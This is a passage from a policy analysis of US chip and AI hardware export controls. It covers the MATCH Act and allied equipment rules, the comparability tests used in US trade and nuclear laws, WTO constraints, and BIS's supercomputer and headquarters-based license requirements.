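The United States restricted exports of its advanced chipmaking tools in October 2022, then spent months persuading Japan and the Netherlands to follow. Japan began restricting exports of 23 types of equipment in July 2023. That September, the Netherlands began requiring licenses for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, which are a generation behind its extreme ultraviolet machines.

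These rules left out some older ASML machines that can still help make advanced chips. In October 2023, BIS asserted control over those machines when bound for advanced Chinese factories, unless the exporting country had them on its own control list. The Netherlands put them on its list in September 2024, and ASML went back to applying to The Hague for export licenses. In 2025 the Dutch government also added some measuring and inspection equipment.

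Allies have tightened their controls both after negotiation and after BIS took over a decision they considered theirs. The effects of the two are hard to separate, because BIS could have used the foreign direct product rule during any of the negotiations.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act would put a deadline on this process. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced it in the House on April 2, 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). It had bipartisan support in both chambers. The original bill gave allies 150 days to match US restrictions, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it.

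Baumgartner's revised text for the committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), allows more time. The head of BIS and the Secretary of State, in coordination with the Departments of Energy and Defense, would carry out four steps, with each deadline running from enactment:

- Within 90 days, they identify "chokepoint" equipment, meaning tools and components that China and other countries of concern cannot make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. They also identify the factories that make advanced chips in those countries.
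- They begin talks with allied supplier countries at once, and report to Congress on the results within 120 days.
- Within 240 days, they either certify that every allied supplier has adopted the required controls or give Congress a list of those that have not. Commerce can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days, if allies are taking verifiable steps.
- For any country on the list, Commerce must extend US controls to its equipment. One method that the text suggests is to remove existing license exemptions, which would presumably include the ones from December 2024.

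To qualify for the December 2024 exemption, an ally would have to do much more than it does now. It would have to require licenses, with a presumption of denial, for chokepoint equipment sent anywhere in China, or have other policies with "the same practical effect". It would also have to restrict nearly everything sent to the advanced chip factories there. The talks are also meant to cover licenses for servicing machines, including repairs and software updates. Existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's memory chip plant in Xi'an, are largely outside these controls.

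If an ally later adopted all the controls, the agencies would be allowed, but not required, to end or modify the American controls on its goods. If the ally then weakened its own controls, the agencies would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days of finding out. An ally could therefore meet every requirement and still face American controls, which seems to weaken the incentive to cooperate. The act would expire after five years.

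The bill has since become part of the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In early December, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, said that it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). But *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the defense bill text released on December 8 included it and that the House could vote that week. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that this version was softer than the original. It would still ban the use of US technology in exports to China of several advanced tools that China can currently buy. The Senate would also have to pass the defense bill, and the president would have to sign it.

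### The case for pressure

If an American toolmaker cannot sell to a Chinese factory but a Japanese competitor can, the American company loses a customer and China loses little. The MATCH Act's Senate sponsors, Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Andy Kim, want to stop adversaries from buying tools "that they cannot build themselves" from the United States or its partners (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). American Compass, a conservative think tank, and two other groups wrote to House leaders that China was exploiting gaps in the current controls.

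BIS's 2024 finding is better evidence, because the agency sees license applications and intelligence that outside groups do not. ASML's accounts support the same conclusion. China accounted for nearly half of the company's sales of new machines in the first three quarters of 2024, which suggests that Chinese companies could buy a lot of equipment legally and were buying it before new restrictions could stop them. The figure is not evidence of smuggling or lax Dutch licensing, because much of the equipment was older and unrestricted by any government, and some of the sales filled orders from earlier years.

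The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, disagrees that there is a gap. After a meeting of trade ministers in late November, he said that European controls are effective and that there is no leakage, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, summarizes reporting by POLITICO. He may be right that European companies obey European rules, but the American complaint is mainly that those rules allow too much.

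### The case against

Šefčovič also said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed." At the same meeting, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill, Xinhua reported. A few days earlier, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told his parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). Members of parliament then wrote to Congress, warning that the United States could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026).

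The costs would fall unevenly. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, IO+ reported, and Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron in Japan could lose sales too. IO+'s earlier article *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion in ASML sales was at risk. South Korea gave up very little when it quickly matched the Russia controls in 2022, so its response is a poor guide to what the Netherlands would do now.

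Foreign companies could also design their products without American parts so that US rules no longer apply. The satellite industry is the usual precedent. After the United States put commercial satellites under its arms export rules in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space began advertising satellites without controlled American parts, which customers could launch on Chinese rockets. Congress relaxed the rules more than a decade later, partly because American suppliers had lost business. Avoiding American parts proved difficult, though, and some of the European satellites turned out to contain them.

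Avoiding American technology would be even harder for a toolmaker. ASML makes light sources for its machines in San Diego. Replacing them would not be enough under the April text of the U.S. House of Representatives version, which also covers foreign machines containing chips that American tools presumably helped to make. ASML would need chips made without any American equipment, and no supply chain can provide them at the quality it needs. The United States could therefore probably force compliance in the short run. The longer-run danger is that doing so would give European and Japanese companies the same reason China already has to build a supply chain without American technology.

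### Export rules and domestic laws

All of these conditions, including the MATCH Act's, concern how a country treats the same kinds of goods that the United States restricts. The moratorium bill's condition instead concerns how a country regulates AI products, employment and the environment at home. This difference matters more than the shared idea of rewarding countries with similar laws.

The United States gives up little by exempting the Netherlands, because a Dutch refusal keeps a lithography machine out of Shanghai as well as an American refusal would. The moratorium bill's model laws don't provide similar protection. If Ireland required union labor at its data centers, for example, that law would not control where American chips went afterwards. The exemption would reward Ireland for a policy that Sanders favors, and the United States would have to decide whether promoting that policy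 justified exporting the chips.

Export controls are also easier to compare. The EU and the United States number many items on their control lists in the same way, so an official can put the two versions of entry 3B001 side by side. Judging how the rules work in practice is harder, because two countries with identical lists can refuse very different numbers of licenses. But even "the same practical effect" is a much clearer standard than comparability to a future American law against job displacement.

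A government can often match an export control through regulation alone, as the Netherlands did with ASML's older machines. The moratorium bill would require most countries to pass several major laws on subjects their voters care about, and a prime minister who badly wanted American chips might still lose the vote. A country that failed would also lose more than under the MATCH Act. The Netherlands, for example, could lose control over some of its sales to China under the MATCH Act, while the moratorium bill would cut off American chips for its own AI data centers.

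The Australia and UK finding comes closest to what the moratorium bill would require, because Australia changed its criminal law to get the exemption. But the changes concerned defense technology and who could receive it. If Congress rewrote section 4 to follow this model, Commerce would assess whether Ireland stops AI chips from being sent on to places the United States restricts. Ireland could meet that test fairly soon, and Commerce could verify that it had, but the test would give Ireland no reason to review AI products before release.

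## How other trade laws judge whether a foreign law is comparable

The moratorium bill does not define "comparable" and gives Commerce no procedure for judging foreign laws. Two American import bans already depend on such judgments, one protecting sea turtles and the other dolphins, whales and seals. Neither worked well at first, and both improved largely because foreign governments or American courts forced officials to supply details that Congress had left out. A third law, on nuclear exports, mostly avoids the problem by requiring the buyer's government to sign an agreement.

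### Shrimp and sea turtles

Shrimp trawlers accidentally catch sea turtles, which drown in the nets. American trawlers must use turtle excluder devices, grids that steer turtles out through an opening. In 1989 Congress banned shrimp imports from countries whose fishing endangered turtles, unless the State Department certified each year that the country had a protection program and a rate of accidental catches "comparable" to the American ones.

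The State Department initially applied the law only around the Caribbean and the western Atlantic, where countries had three years to adjust. Environmental groups sued, and in December 1995 a court ruled that the ban covered the whole world, which left Asian exporters about four months to comply. To qualify, a country in practice had to make its trawlers use excluder devices, whatever else it did to protect turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

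In *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, accepted that a country may restrict trade to protect turtles. But it found that the United States had applied its ban on shrimp imports unfairly. The United States demanded essentially the same turtle protection program from every exporting country, without asking whether it suited local conditions. It rejected shrimp caught with turtle excluder devices if the exporting country wasn't certified. It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had made no serious attempt to negotiate with the four countries that complained. It also gave countries that were denied certification no hearing, written reasons or appeal.

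The State Department fixed most of this in 1999 by rewriting its guidelines, without a change to the statute. A country can now qualify with a different program if it shows that its program protects turtles as well as the American one. By mid-March, the department warns countries that seem likely to fail and explains why. It then considers new evidence before deciding by May 1. It also admits shrimp from uncertified countries if the exporter and a government official declare that the boats used excluder devices. Several Australian fisheries have sold shrimp to the United States under exceptions like this, although Australia as a whole was not certified.

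Malaysia objected that the new version still imposed American policy, and that the United States should have to conclude a treaty before banning anything. The Appellate Body disagreed in 2001. According to IATP, an American farm and trade policy institute, it saw "an important difference" between requiring the same program and requiring one "comparable in effectiveness". It also ruled that a serious effort to negotiate was enough, even if no treaty resulted.

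So a vague statute can survive a legal challenge if officials apply it flexibly, and Commerce could write similar rules for the moratorium bill. But officials can compare effectiveness only if they can measure or estimate a result, such as how many turtles a fishery kills. Most of the bill's model laws have no such measure, and there are no American results yet for a foreign law to match.

### Marine mammals and 2,500 fisheries

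The Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 says that the government "shall ban" fish caught with methods that kill or seriously injure marine mammals "in excess of United States standards." For decades the government did little to enforce this. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), a part of the Commerce Department also known as NOAA Fisheries, wrote detailed rules only in 2016, after a lawsuit. It then gave foreign governments five years to prepare and extended the deadline three times. Another settlement forced it to decide, according to the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Lutnick* (2026). The moratorium bill's "shall prohibit" is no stronger than the Act's "shall ban," which did not prevent this delay.

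Under NMFS's *Fish and Fish Product Import Provisions of the Marine Mammal Protection Act* (2016), a government applies separately for each fishery that sells to the United States. It must show that it bans the intentional killing of marine mammals during fishing, or certify that its exports do not involve any. For fisheries with more than a remote risk of accidentally killing them, it also needs a regulatory program "comparable in effectiveness" to the American one. The agency looks for population surveys, a register of boats, mandatory reporting of deaths and injuries, monitoring, and measures to keep deaths below a limit.

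The American formula for that limit is:

Limit = minimum population × recovery factor × half the maximum growth rate

For a dolphin population of at least 5,000, with a maximum growth rate of 4% a year and a recovery factor of 0.5, the limit is 5,000 × 0.02 (half the maximum growth rate) × 0.5, or 50 deaths a year. The recovery factor is lower for populations in more danger. American law also sets a long-term goal of reducing deaths to insignificant levels, which NMFS defines as 10% of the limit, or five deaths a year in this example.

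Cole, the NMFS official in charge of the program, wrote in an internal memo, *Issuance of Marine Mammal Protection Act (MMPA) Comparability Findings* (2025), that even with a formula, the comparison was far more complex and time-consuming than the agency had expected. Many governments had never dealt with the problem before, and their data varied widely. NMFS built an online application system and a table of known marine mammal populations for countries that could not do their own surveys. Where a translated law was unclear, NMFS ultimately accepted the foreign government's interpretation.

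NMFS also had to decide what counted as "United States standards". American fisheries sometimes exceed the limit on accidental marine mammal deaths, and the law does not require the agency to close them when they do. Cole's memo therefore defined the standards as the measures American fishing boats must follow, so that foreign fisheries did not have to meet targets that American ones sometimes miss.

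NMFS sent preliminary refusals, with reasons, in December 2024 and January 2025, and governments could respond with new evidence. It announced its decisions in September 2025. It approved all fisheries from 89 nations, some from 34, and none from 12, according to NOAA Fisheries (2025). It refused 240 of about 2,500 fisheries, a little under 10%. Import bans began on January 1, 2026. The findings last until the end of 2029, but a country can reapply at any time. NOAA Fisheries' *Marine Mammal Protection Act Comparability Finding Determinations for Harvesting Nations* shows that Grenada, Ireland, New Caledonia and Suriname had secured approval for all their fisheries this way by July 2026.

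Because NMFS judges each fishery separately, a country with one banned fishery can keep selling fish from its others to the United States. A foreign official may have to certify that a shipment did not come from the banned fishery. The 2016 rule also covers countries that process or resell other countries' fish, which must show that they can keep banned fish out of their exports to the United States. The moratorium bill has no equivalent of either provision. An Irish data center that voluntarily followed all the model laws still could not buy American chips.

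### What the courts added

Importers and environmentalists have challenged the findings. Seafood companies and a restaurant group sued in October 2025 over bans on swimming crab from Indonesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Vietnam. The government agreed to reconsider, and in May 2026 NMFS approved all but the Philippine fisheries. That month an environmental group sued over approvals for eight other countries or territories, including Norway, India and the United Kingdom.

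The longest dispute is over New Zealand's Māui dolphin, one of the world's smallest and rarest. In November 2022 the U.S. Court of International Trade banned imports of several kinds of fish caught in waters where the dolphins live. It lifted the ban in April 2024, after NMFS found New Zealand's rules comparable. But in *Māui and Hector's Dolphin Defenders NZ Inc. v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2025), the court threw out that finding, which ran to only seven pages, because NMFS had not explained how New Zealand's program matched the goal of bringing deaths close to zero. New Zealand had answered "no" on its application when asked whether it had an overarching regulation with that goal.

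NMFS then made a new finding and explained it at much greater length. It estimated that fishing killed 0.056 Māui dolphins a year, or about one every 18 years, and argued that New Zealand's rules could differ from American ones if they achieved comparable results. In July 2026 the U.S. Court of International Trade (2026) refused to reimpose the ban while the case continued, finding this part of the reasoning adequate at that early stage. The court applied the usual test for American agencies, which is whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its conclusion, and did not decide for itself whether the two systems were equivalent.

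There is less evidence that the bans change foreign law. A New Zealand fisheries official told the court that her government changed none of the relevant fishing measures during the 17-month ban. The United States buys only about 8% of New Zealand's wild-caught finfish exports, so the pressure was weak. The threat of a ban may have had more effect than the ban itself. The dolphin group says New Zealand sped up its protection plan after environmentalists first asked for a ban. Chip buyers would face much more pressure, but the moratorium bill would also require far bigger changes from their governments.

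### Nuclear exports

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act instead bars American companies from exporting a reactor or reactor fuel unless the buyer's country has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists nine conditions that the agreement must meet when the partner has no recognized right to nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must inspect all the country's peaceful nuclear activities. The country must promise not to use American material for weapons or any military purpose, and it needs American consent to enrich, reprocess or transfer that material. If the country tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the material and equipment back.

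The president decides whether to approve an agreement. The State Department assesses the proliferation risks, and Congress gets 90 days to review the text, not counting some adjournments. An agreement that meets all nine conditions can then take effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the president can veto. An agreement that the president exempts from any of the conditions needs Congress's approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then licenses individual exports, so it can still refuse a reactor to a country that has an agreement.

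The commission can also license some reactor components, but not whole reactors or nuclear fuel, for export to countries without an agreement. The buyer's government must accept inspections of the components, promise not to use them for explosives and agree not to pass them on without American consent. A chip law could similarly let a data center in a country without an agreement buy a small number of servers if it accepted inspections.

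An agreement states exactly what the foreign government must do, but negotiators can also give a favored buyer easier terms. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and American officials cited its agreement as a model. On August 24, 2026, the Trump administration sent Congress an agreement with Saudi Arabia, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a nonproliferation advocacy group. The administration said the agreement met the highest nonproliferation standard, but the association saw signs that it would allow some enrichment and would not require the additional protocol, which gives the IAEA broader inspection powers. Congress had made that protocol a condition in 2019 but let the president waive it by sending a report and waiting 90 days.

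The nuclear system also depends on inspectors who can count fuel rods and weigh uranium. No international agency inspects data centers, and an agreement on chips would require inspectors to have evidence beyond what they could see by looking at the servers, such as usage records or data from monitoring built into the hardware.

### Why exports are harder

By the time shrimp reach an American port, any harm the law is meant to prevent has already happened, and customs officers can stop the shipment. A server is used after delivery, and by then the buyer's country may have repealed the laws that made the country eligible. The nuclear law addresses this with obligations that continue after delivery. The National Marine Fisheries Service doesn't need such obligations because fish arrive in new shipments each year, and it can ban the next one.

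American fishing companies supported the marine mammal rule because it held foreign competitors to the standards that American companies already had to meet. An export ban takes customers away from American companies, so Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby for a definition of "comparable" that more foreign laws could satisfy.

Environmental groups forced NMFS to act by suing in the Court of International Trade, whose power to hear those cases comes from a law on import embargoes. Outside groups might not be able to do the same with an export ban. Congress also exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the ordinary court review of agency action. If Commerce ran the ban under that act, outsiders would find it hard to challenge a lenient finding or Commerce's failure to make a finding.

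### Would an export ban break WTO rules?

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, forbids both import and export bans, with narrow exceptions such as temporary measures against critical shortages. Section 4 of the moratorium bill would almost certainly violate this article. It would probably also violate the rules against discriminating between WTO members, because it would allow sales to one country and forbid the same sales to another.

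A government restricting imports can sometimes avoid Article XI by arguing that it applies an ordinary product rule to domestic and foreign goods alike. That argument comes from Article III, which does not cover exports, so the United States would have to rely on one of the treaty's general or security exceptions.

The general exceptions in Article XX allow measures that are necessary to protect public morals or human life and health. They also allow measures related to conserving exhaustible natural resources, if the government also restricts production or consumption at home. The United States could argue that reviewing AI products protects life and that the limits on data centers conserve resources. The construction halt would help the conservation argument, since China lost WTO disputes over its export limits on raw materials and rare earths partly because it had not restricted its own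 industries in the same way. The public morals exception is flexible and might cover some of the labor conditions. A requirement to share technology companies' wealth with Americans would be much harder to justify under any of these exceptions.

Even a measure with a permitted purpose must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation. The shrimp ban failed this test in 1998, and section 4 as written would probably fail it too. Section 4 does not provide for negotiations, hearings or reasons, and a responsible buyer has no way to qualify if its country's law is not judged comparable. Existing American data centers could keep running AI models, while an Irish data center could not buy an American server to replace a broken one. Commerce could fix some of this by regulation, as the State Department did for shrimp.

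The Appellate Body also noted in 1998 that sea turtles migrate through American waters, which gave the United States its own interest in protecting them. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon in Ireland could also threaten Americans, but Irish electricity prices would not. A condition limited to AI safety would therefore be easier to defend than the bill's whole list.

The security exception in Article XXI of the GATT lets a country take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns trade in arms or supplies for a military, or is taken during a war "or other emergency in international relations". Nuclear export controls easily qualify, as do many controls on chips for China's military, but restrictions on civilian buyers are more debatable. In December 2022 China filed a WTO complaint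 against the American chip controls, and the United States replied that national security decisions were not for the WTO to review.

The United States argues that each country decides for itself when the security exception applies, because the text includes the words "it considers". WTO panels have rejected that reading since 2019, when one reviewed Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine. It held that a panel can check whether an emergency exists, but that the country has wide discretion over how to respond. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine were plainly in a state of emergency. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security defense of steel and aluminum tariffs because it found no emergency serious enough.

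Under the panels' reading, the moratorium bill would be very difficult to defend. A chatbot company in Dublin does not supply a military, and the United States has no emergency in its relations with Ireland. The best counterargument is that a race to build dangerous AI is an international emergency. A panel might accept this if governments had begun treating the race as an emergency, but a ban that also demanded project labor agreements would be hard to see as a response to that emergency.

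A WTO ruling might have little effect because the Appellate Body has lacked a quorum since December 2019. A country that loses before a panel can therefore block the result by appealing, as the United States did in the steel dispute. But other governments can retaliate outside the WTO. Under an EU law in force since December 2023, the EU can restrict trade and investment from a country that uses economic pressure to make the EU or a member state adopt a particular policy. Telling Ireland to rewrite its labor and energy laws or lose its supply of AI chips would come close to meeting that definition.

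## The supercomputer rule of 2022 and the headquarters rule of 2023

The moratorium bill would restrict hardware according to the kind of computing site that will use it. BIS has had a similar rule since October 2022, when it began requiring licenses for ordinary chips and computers going into supercomputers in China. That rule depended on the size and location of the machine, so a Chinese company could avoid it by building its data center in another country. In November 2023 BIS therefore added a test based on who owns the buyer.

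### How big is a supercomputer?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) defines a supercomputer as a computing system that can theoretically reach 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. One petaflops is a thousand trillion calculations a second. Precision is the number of bits the machine uses to store each number, and scientific simulations often need 64 bits.

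The volume equals 400 racks, each 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high:

4 × 4 × 6.5 × 400 = 41,600 cubic feet

Placed side by side, the racks would cover 6,400 square feet, a square 80 feet on each side. The volume can include adjacent floors of a building and the empty space between racks, so splitting the machine between two adjacent floors does not avoid the test.

In June 2022 the TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers, included seven machines with a theoretical peak above the 2022 rule's threshold of 100 petaflops at 64 bits. The two Chinese machines among them were Sunway TaihuLight, at about 125 petaflops, and Tianhe-2A, at about 101.

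AI chips reach it with much less equipment. Nvidia advertises 67 teraflops (trillion calculations a second) at 64 bits for the main data center version of the H100, using circuits specialized for multiplying matrices. The definition counts theoretical maximum capacity, so this is probably the right figure:

100,000 teraflops ÷ 67 = about 1,493 chips

The H100's general-purpose circuits reach only 34 teraflops, and using that figure would raise the number of chips needed to about 2,900. The 32-bit test requires nearly 3,000, but a system has to meet only one of the two tests, so roughly 1,500 H100s make a supercomputer. They fit in 187 eight-chip servers, which draw about 2 megawatts before cooling. With four servers to a rack, they fill 47 racks, about an eighth of the permitted volume, so the volume limit hardly matters for a modern AI cluster.

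### What the control forbids

The supercomputer control is in section 744.23 of the EAR. The H100 already needed a license for China because of its performance, so the control mattered mainly for less powerful hardware. An American company could sell an ordinary server processor to a bank in Shanghai without a license, but it needed one if it knew the processor would go into a supercomputer there. The control also covers parts for operating, maintaining or repairing the supercomputer. It applies no matter who made the main chips, so it also covers parts for a supercomputer built around Huawei processors.

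BIS reviews these applications under a presumption of denial, and no license exception applies. One company asked the agency to allow replacement parts for machines that American firms had lawfully supplied before October 2022. BIS refused because it no longer supported the use of those items in China.

BIS imposed the control mainly because of concerns about weapons design. China's National University of Defense Technology had used American processors and boards in its Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which the US government believed were involved in nuclear explosive activities. In 2015, BIS added the university to its Entity List of organizations that need a license for specified American goods. By 2022, the list also included seven of China's national supercomputing centers. BIS can only list organizations it has identified, whereas the end-use control covers a new laboratory from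 its first order if the seller knows what the laboratory is building.

BIS expected 1,600 extra license applications a year from the new controls on listed chips and computers, but only five from section 744.23, which also restricts supplies to advanced chip factories. The number of applications is a poor measure of the section's effect, since few companies will apply for a license that BIS has said it will probably refuse.

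The control first applied only to mainland China and Hong Kong. A January 2023 update, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), added Macau, and the November 2023 rule extended the control to all countries in Group D:5.

Companies had trouble telling which equipment the control covered. BIS agreed that the control did not cover a supercomputer maker's office network equipment, as long as nobody used that equipment to build or run the supercomputer. When another company asked about standalone data storage, BIS replied that such storage is not a component of a computer but does count as a component under this control.

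### Why ownership matters

Suppose a Chinese cloud company ordered 5,000 H100s in early 2023 for a data center in Frankfurt. The chips needed no license for Germany. The cluster was far above the supercomputer threshold, but the end-use control did not apply because the cluster was outside China. The company's engineers in Beijing could then use it over the internet to train the models BIS was trying to prevent.

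BIS cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centers abroad. From November 17, 2023, a seller needed a license for advanced chips if it knew the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement applied even in allied countries such as Germany and Japan, and BIS would presumptively deny applications. In April 2024, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) clarified that a restriction on license exceptions also covered these companies "wherever located". The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China kept the presumption of denial for these companies' foreign offices (Federal Register, 2026).

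BIS called this an end-use control, but it works as an end-user control because the seller has to find out who owns the Frankfurt data center, not predict what it will compute. A company can choose a new site for a data center fairly easily, but changing its ultimate parent usually means selling the business.

The drawback of this simplicity is that the license requirement does not depend on what the chips are for. The rule has no minimum size, so a Chinese carmaker's German subsidiary needs a license for even one H100 server to run crash simulations. A Malaysian cloud company whose only customers are Chinese AI developers does not need one under this rule. BIS knew about rented computing in 2023 and asked for advice on it, but did not restrict it directly until November 2026.

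The word "headquartered" is also hard to apply. A start-up founded in Beijing might move its registration and senior managers to Singapore while most of its engineers stay in Beijing. If no Chinese company owns it, whether the headquarters rule applies depends on whether its headquarters has really moved. In 2023, BIS asked for comments on how to define the term and whether sellers could get the information needed to apply it.

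### Training models for weapons or military intelligence

On May 13, 2025, BIS issued a policy statement about cloud providers that train AI models for Chinese customers. In it, BIS interpreted older controls, which require a license for almost any item under US jurisdiction if the seller knows the item is for weapons of mass destruction or for a military intelligence service in certain countries.

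Under the statement, selling advanced chips to a cloud provider may require a license if the seller knows that the provider will use them to train a model for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and that the model is for one of those weapons or military intelligence uses or users. A provider that already has the chips may need a license before it starts such training, because the change of use is an in-country transfer. Americans who help with the training may need a license even if they ship nothing. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies involved in such training on the Entity List.

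A Malaysian provider might buy 2,000 H100s to rent to a Chinese chatbot company. The statement did not by itself require a license for that sale. But if the seller learned that the customer was training a model to analyze satellite images for Chinese military intelligence, it would need a license, even for a single server.

A chip seller is several steps removed from any military use of its chips. It sells them to a cloud provider, which rents them to a developer, which trains a model that someone else may use. Military use is even harder to foresee for a general-purpose language model, because a military agency could adopt it a year after training ends. Even under the EAR's broad definition of knowledge, a seller that knows only that the customer is a Chinese AI company will often have no specific reason to expect a military use.

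BIS published a separate list of warning signs the same day. One is a customer that had never bought advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. That is weak evidence, because many honest companies entered the business after ChatGPT appeared a month later. A data center that cannot show it has enough power, cooling and space for the servers is far more suspicious, since it may be planning to send them elsewhere. For military use, the most relevant sign is a cloud provider that cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. Even then, the seller learns only who might use the chips and still does not know what they would do with them.

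### Did the headquarters rule survive?

In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide license requirement for the most powerful chips. BIS put this requirement in section 742.6 of the EAR and merged the headquarters requirement for those chips into it. The headquarters requirement for less powerful controlled chips stayed in section 744.23. In May 2025 BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

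As a result, a seller could reasonably conclude that BIS still wanted a license for weaker chips going to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt, but would ignore a sale of H100s to the same subsidiary. On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, added to the confusion by deciding that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which BIS had to submit to Congress before it could formally take effect. According to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026), the decision probably had little practical effect because the office cannot force BIS to enforce anything.

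On May 31, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters requirement still applied to the most powerful chips because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. The promise not to enforce covered only buyers without a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

The answer fits the purpose of the 2023 rule, and BIS had never announced that Chinese subsidiaries could buy freely. But BIS took a year to give this answer, and a company that had trusted the press release might now learn that it had broken the law. The guidance referred exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations. It also let "bona fide operators of data centers" keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define the phrase, so a Chinese-owned data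 center that received H100s without a license might be able to keep running them if BIS considered it bona fide.

The move between sections also matters because section 744.23 applies only if the seller knows who is behind the buyer, while section 742.6 has no such condition. The law firm Hogan Lovells concludes in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* that BIS could now penalize a seller that did not know its customer had a Chinese parent. This is harsh on a seller whose customer lied, but it makes some sense for ownership, which a careful seller can investigate before shipping. Penalizing a seller that did not know how its customer would later use the hardware would be much harder to justify.

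### What a size test misses

The supercomputer test has some advantages. An engineer can calculate a machine's capacity from its chips, and the test ignores small computers that could do little for a weapons program. It also covers a machine built from many chips that are individually too weak to need a license.

The 2022 supercomputer rule measures the wrong kind of computing for AI. Developers train most models at 16 bits or fewer, and chip designers have been giving up 64-bit performance to make room for this work. Nvidia's newer B300 delivers only about 1.25 teraflops at 64 bits, so reaching 100 petaflops would take 80,000 of them. The 32-bit test applies much sooner, at about 2,700 chips, but those chips could still do roughly four times as much 8-bit work as the 1,500 H100s that reach the threshold. A chip designed with weak 32-bit circuits as well could widen the gap. BIS avoided this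 problem in November 2026 by setting its data center threshold in TPP, which takes low-precision performance into account.

An operator can also divide its chips among several sites. BIS said computers linked over long distances through the internet are not one supercomputer. Four sites in different Chinese cities, with 1,400 H100s each, would therefore each stay below the threshold, although together they would have almost four times the threshold capacity. Training one model across them would be slower and harder than in one building, but they could easily run finished models or train several smaller ones.

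The test also increasingly covers ordinary business. Few computers reached 100 petaflops in 2022, but a 2-megawatt AI data center can now do so. BIS anticipated this and asked in 2023 how to keep controlling supercomputers that serve foreign governments without including purely commercial data centers. Size alone cannot separate the two, because a weapons laboratory and an online retailer can buy the same servers.

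### What a seller can know

A seller may not know how large the finished supercomputer will be. Suppose an American company supplies processors for a Chinese cluster equivalent to 1,000 H100s, and the operator later adds the equivalent of 600 more from other suppliers. The original sale was below the threshold, and the seller may never hear about the expansion. One company told BIS that its customers' computers were a "moving target" and asked for a public list of supercomputer sites. BIS promised to keep adding organizations to the Entity List. It did not expect sellers to collect a statement from every computer user in China, but they had to assess the information that reached them in the normal course of business.

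Under a warning sign that BIS added in 2023, a seller must investigate if a customer has said it intends to build a supercomputer in Macau or a D:5 country, even if construction has not started. This helps when a customer discloses its plans, but it also gives a customer with something to hide a reason to order in small batches and say little.

In the same 2022 rule, BIS set a stricter test for chip factories than for supercomputers. A company selling chipmaking equipment to a factory in China needed a license if it knew the factory made advanced chips or could not tell whether the factory made them. A seller that honestly did not know a supercomputer's size could go ahead with the sale. BIS had used wording similar to the factory test for years in its controls on rockets and drones.

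BIS could apply the factory approach to data centers by requiring a license whenever a seller cannot establish who will use a large shipment of chips. This would reward operators for being open about their customers. It would also cover many harmless sales, because cloud providers often do not know their future customers, and BIS would have to review far more applications.

Another possibility is to build the size limit into the hardware. In 2023 BIS asked for designs that would let chips work together in small groups but not in the large clusters that train the most capable models. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data freely within a group, but the group's connection to the outside would be limited to one gigabyte a second in at least one direction. The chips would use cryptographic keys in tamper-resistant hardware to identify the others in their group. BIS suggested that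 it might exempt such products from the chip controls. If the design worked, the seller would no longer have to guess how large the buyer's cluster might become, though a small group of chips could still run a finished model for a military customer.

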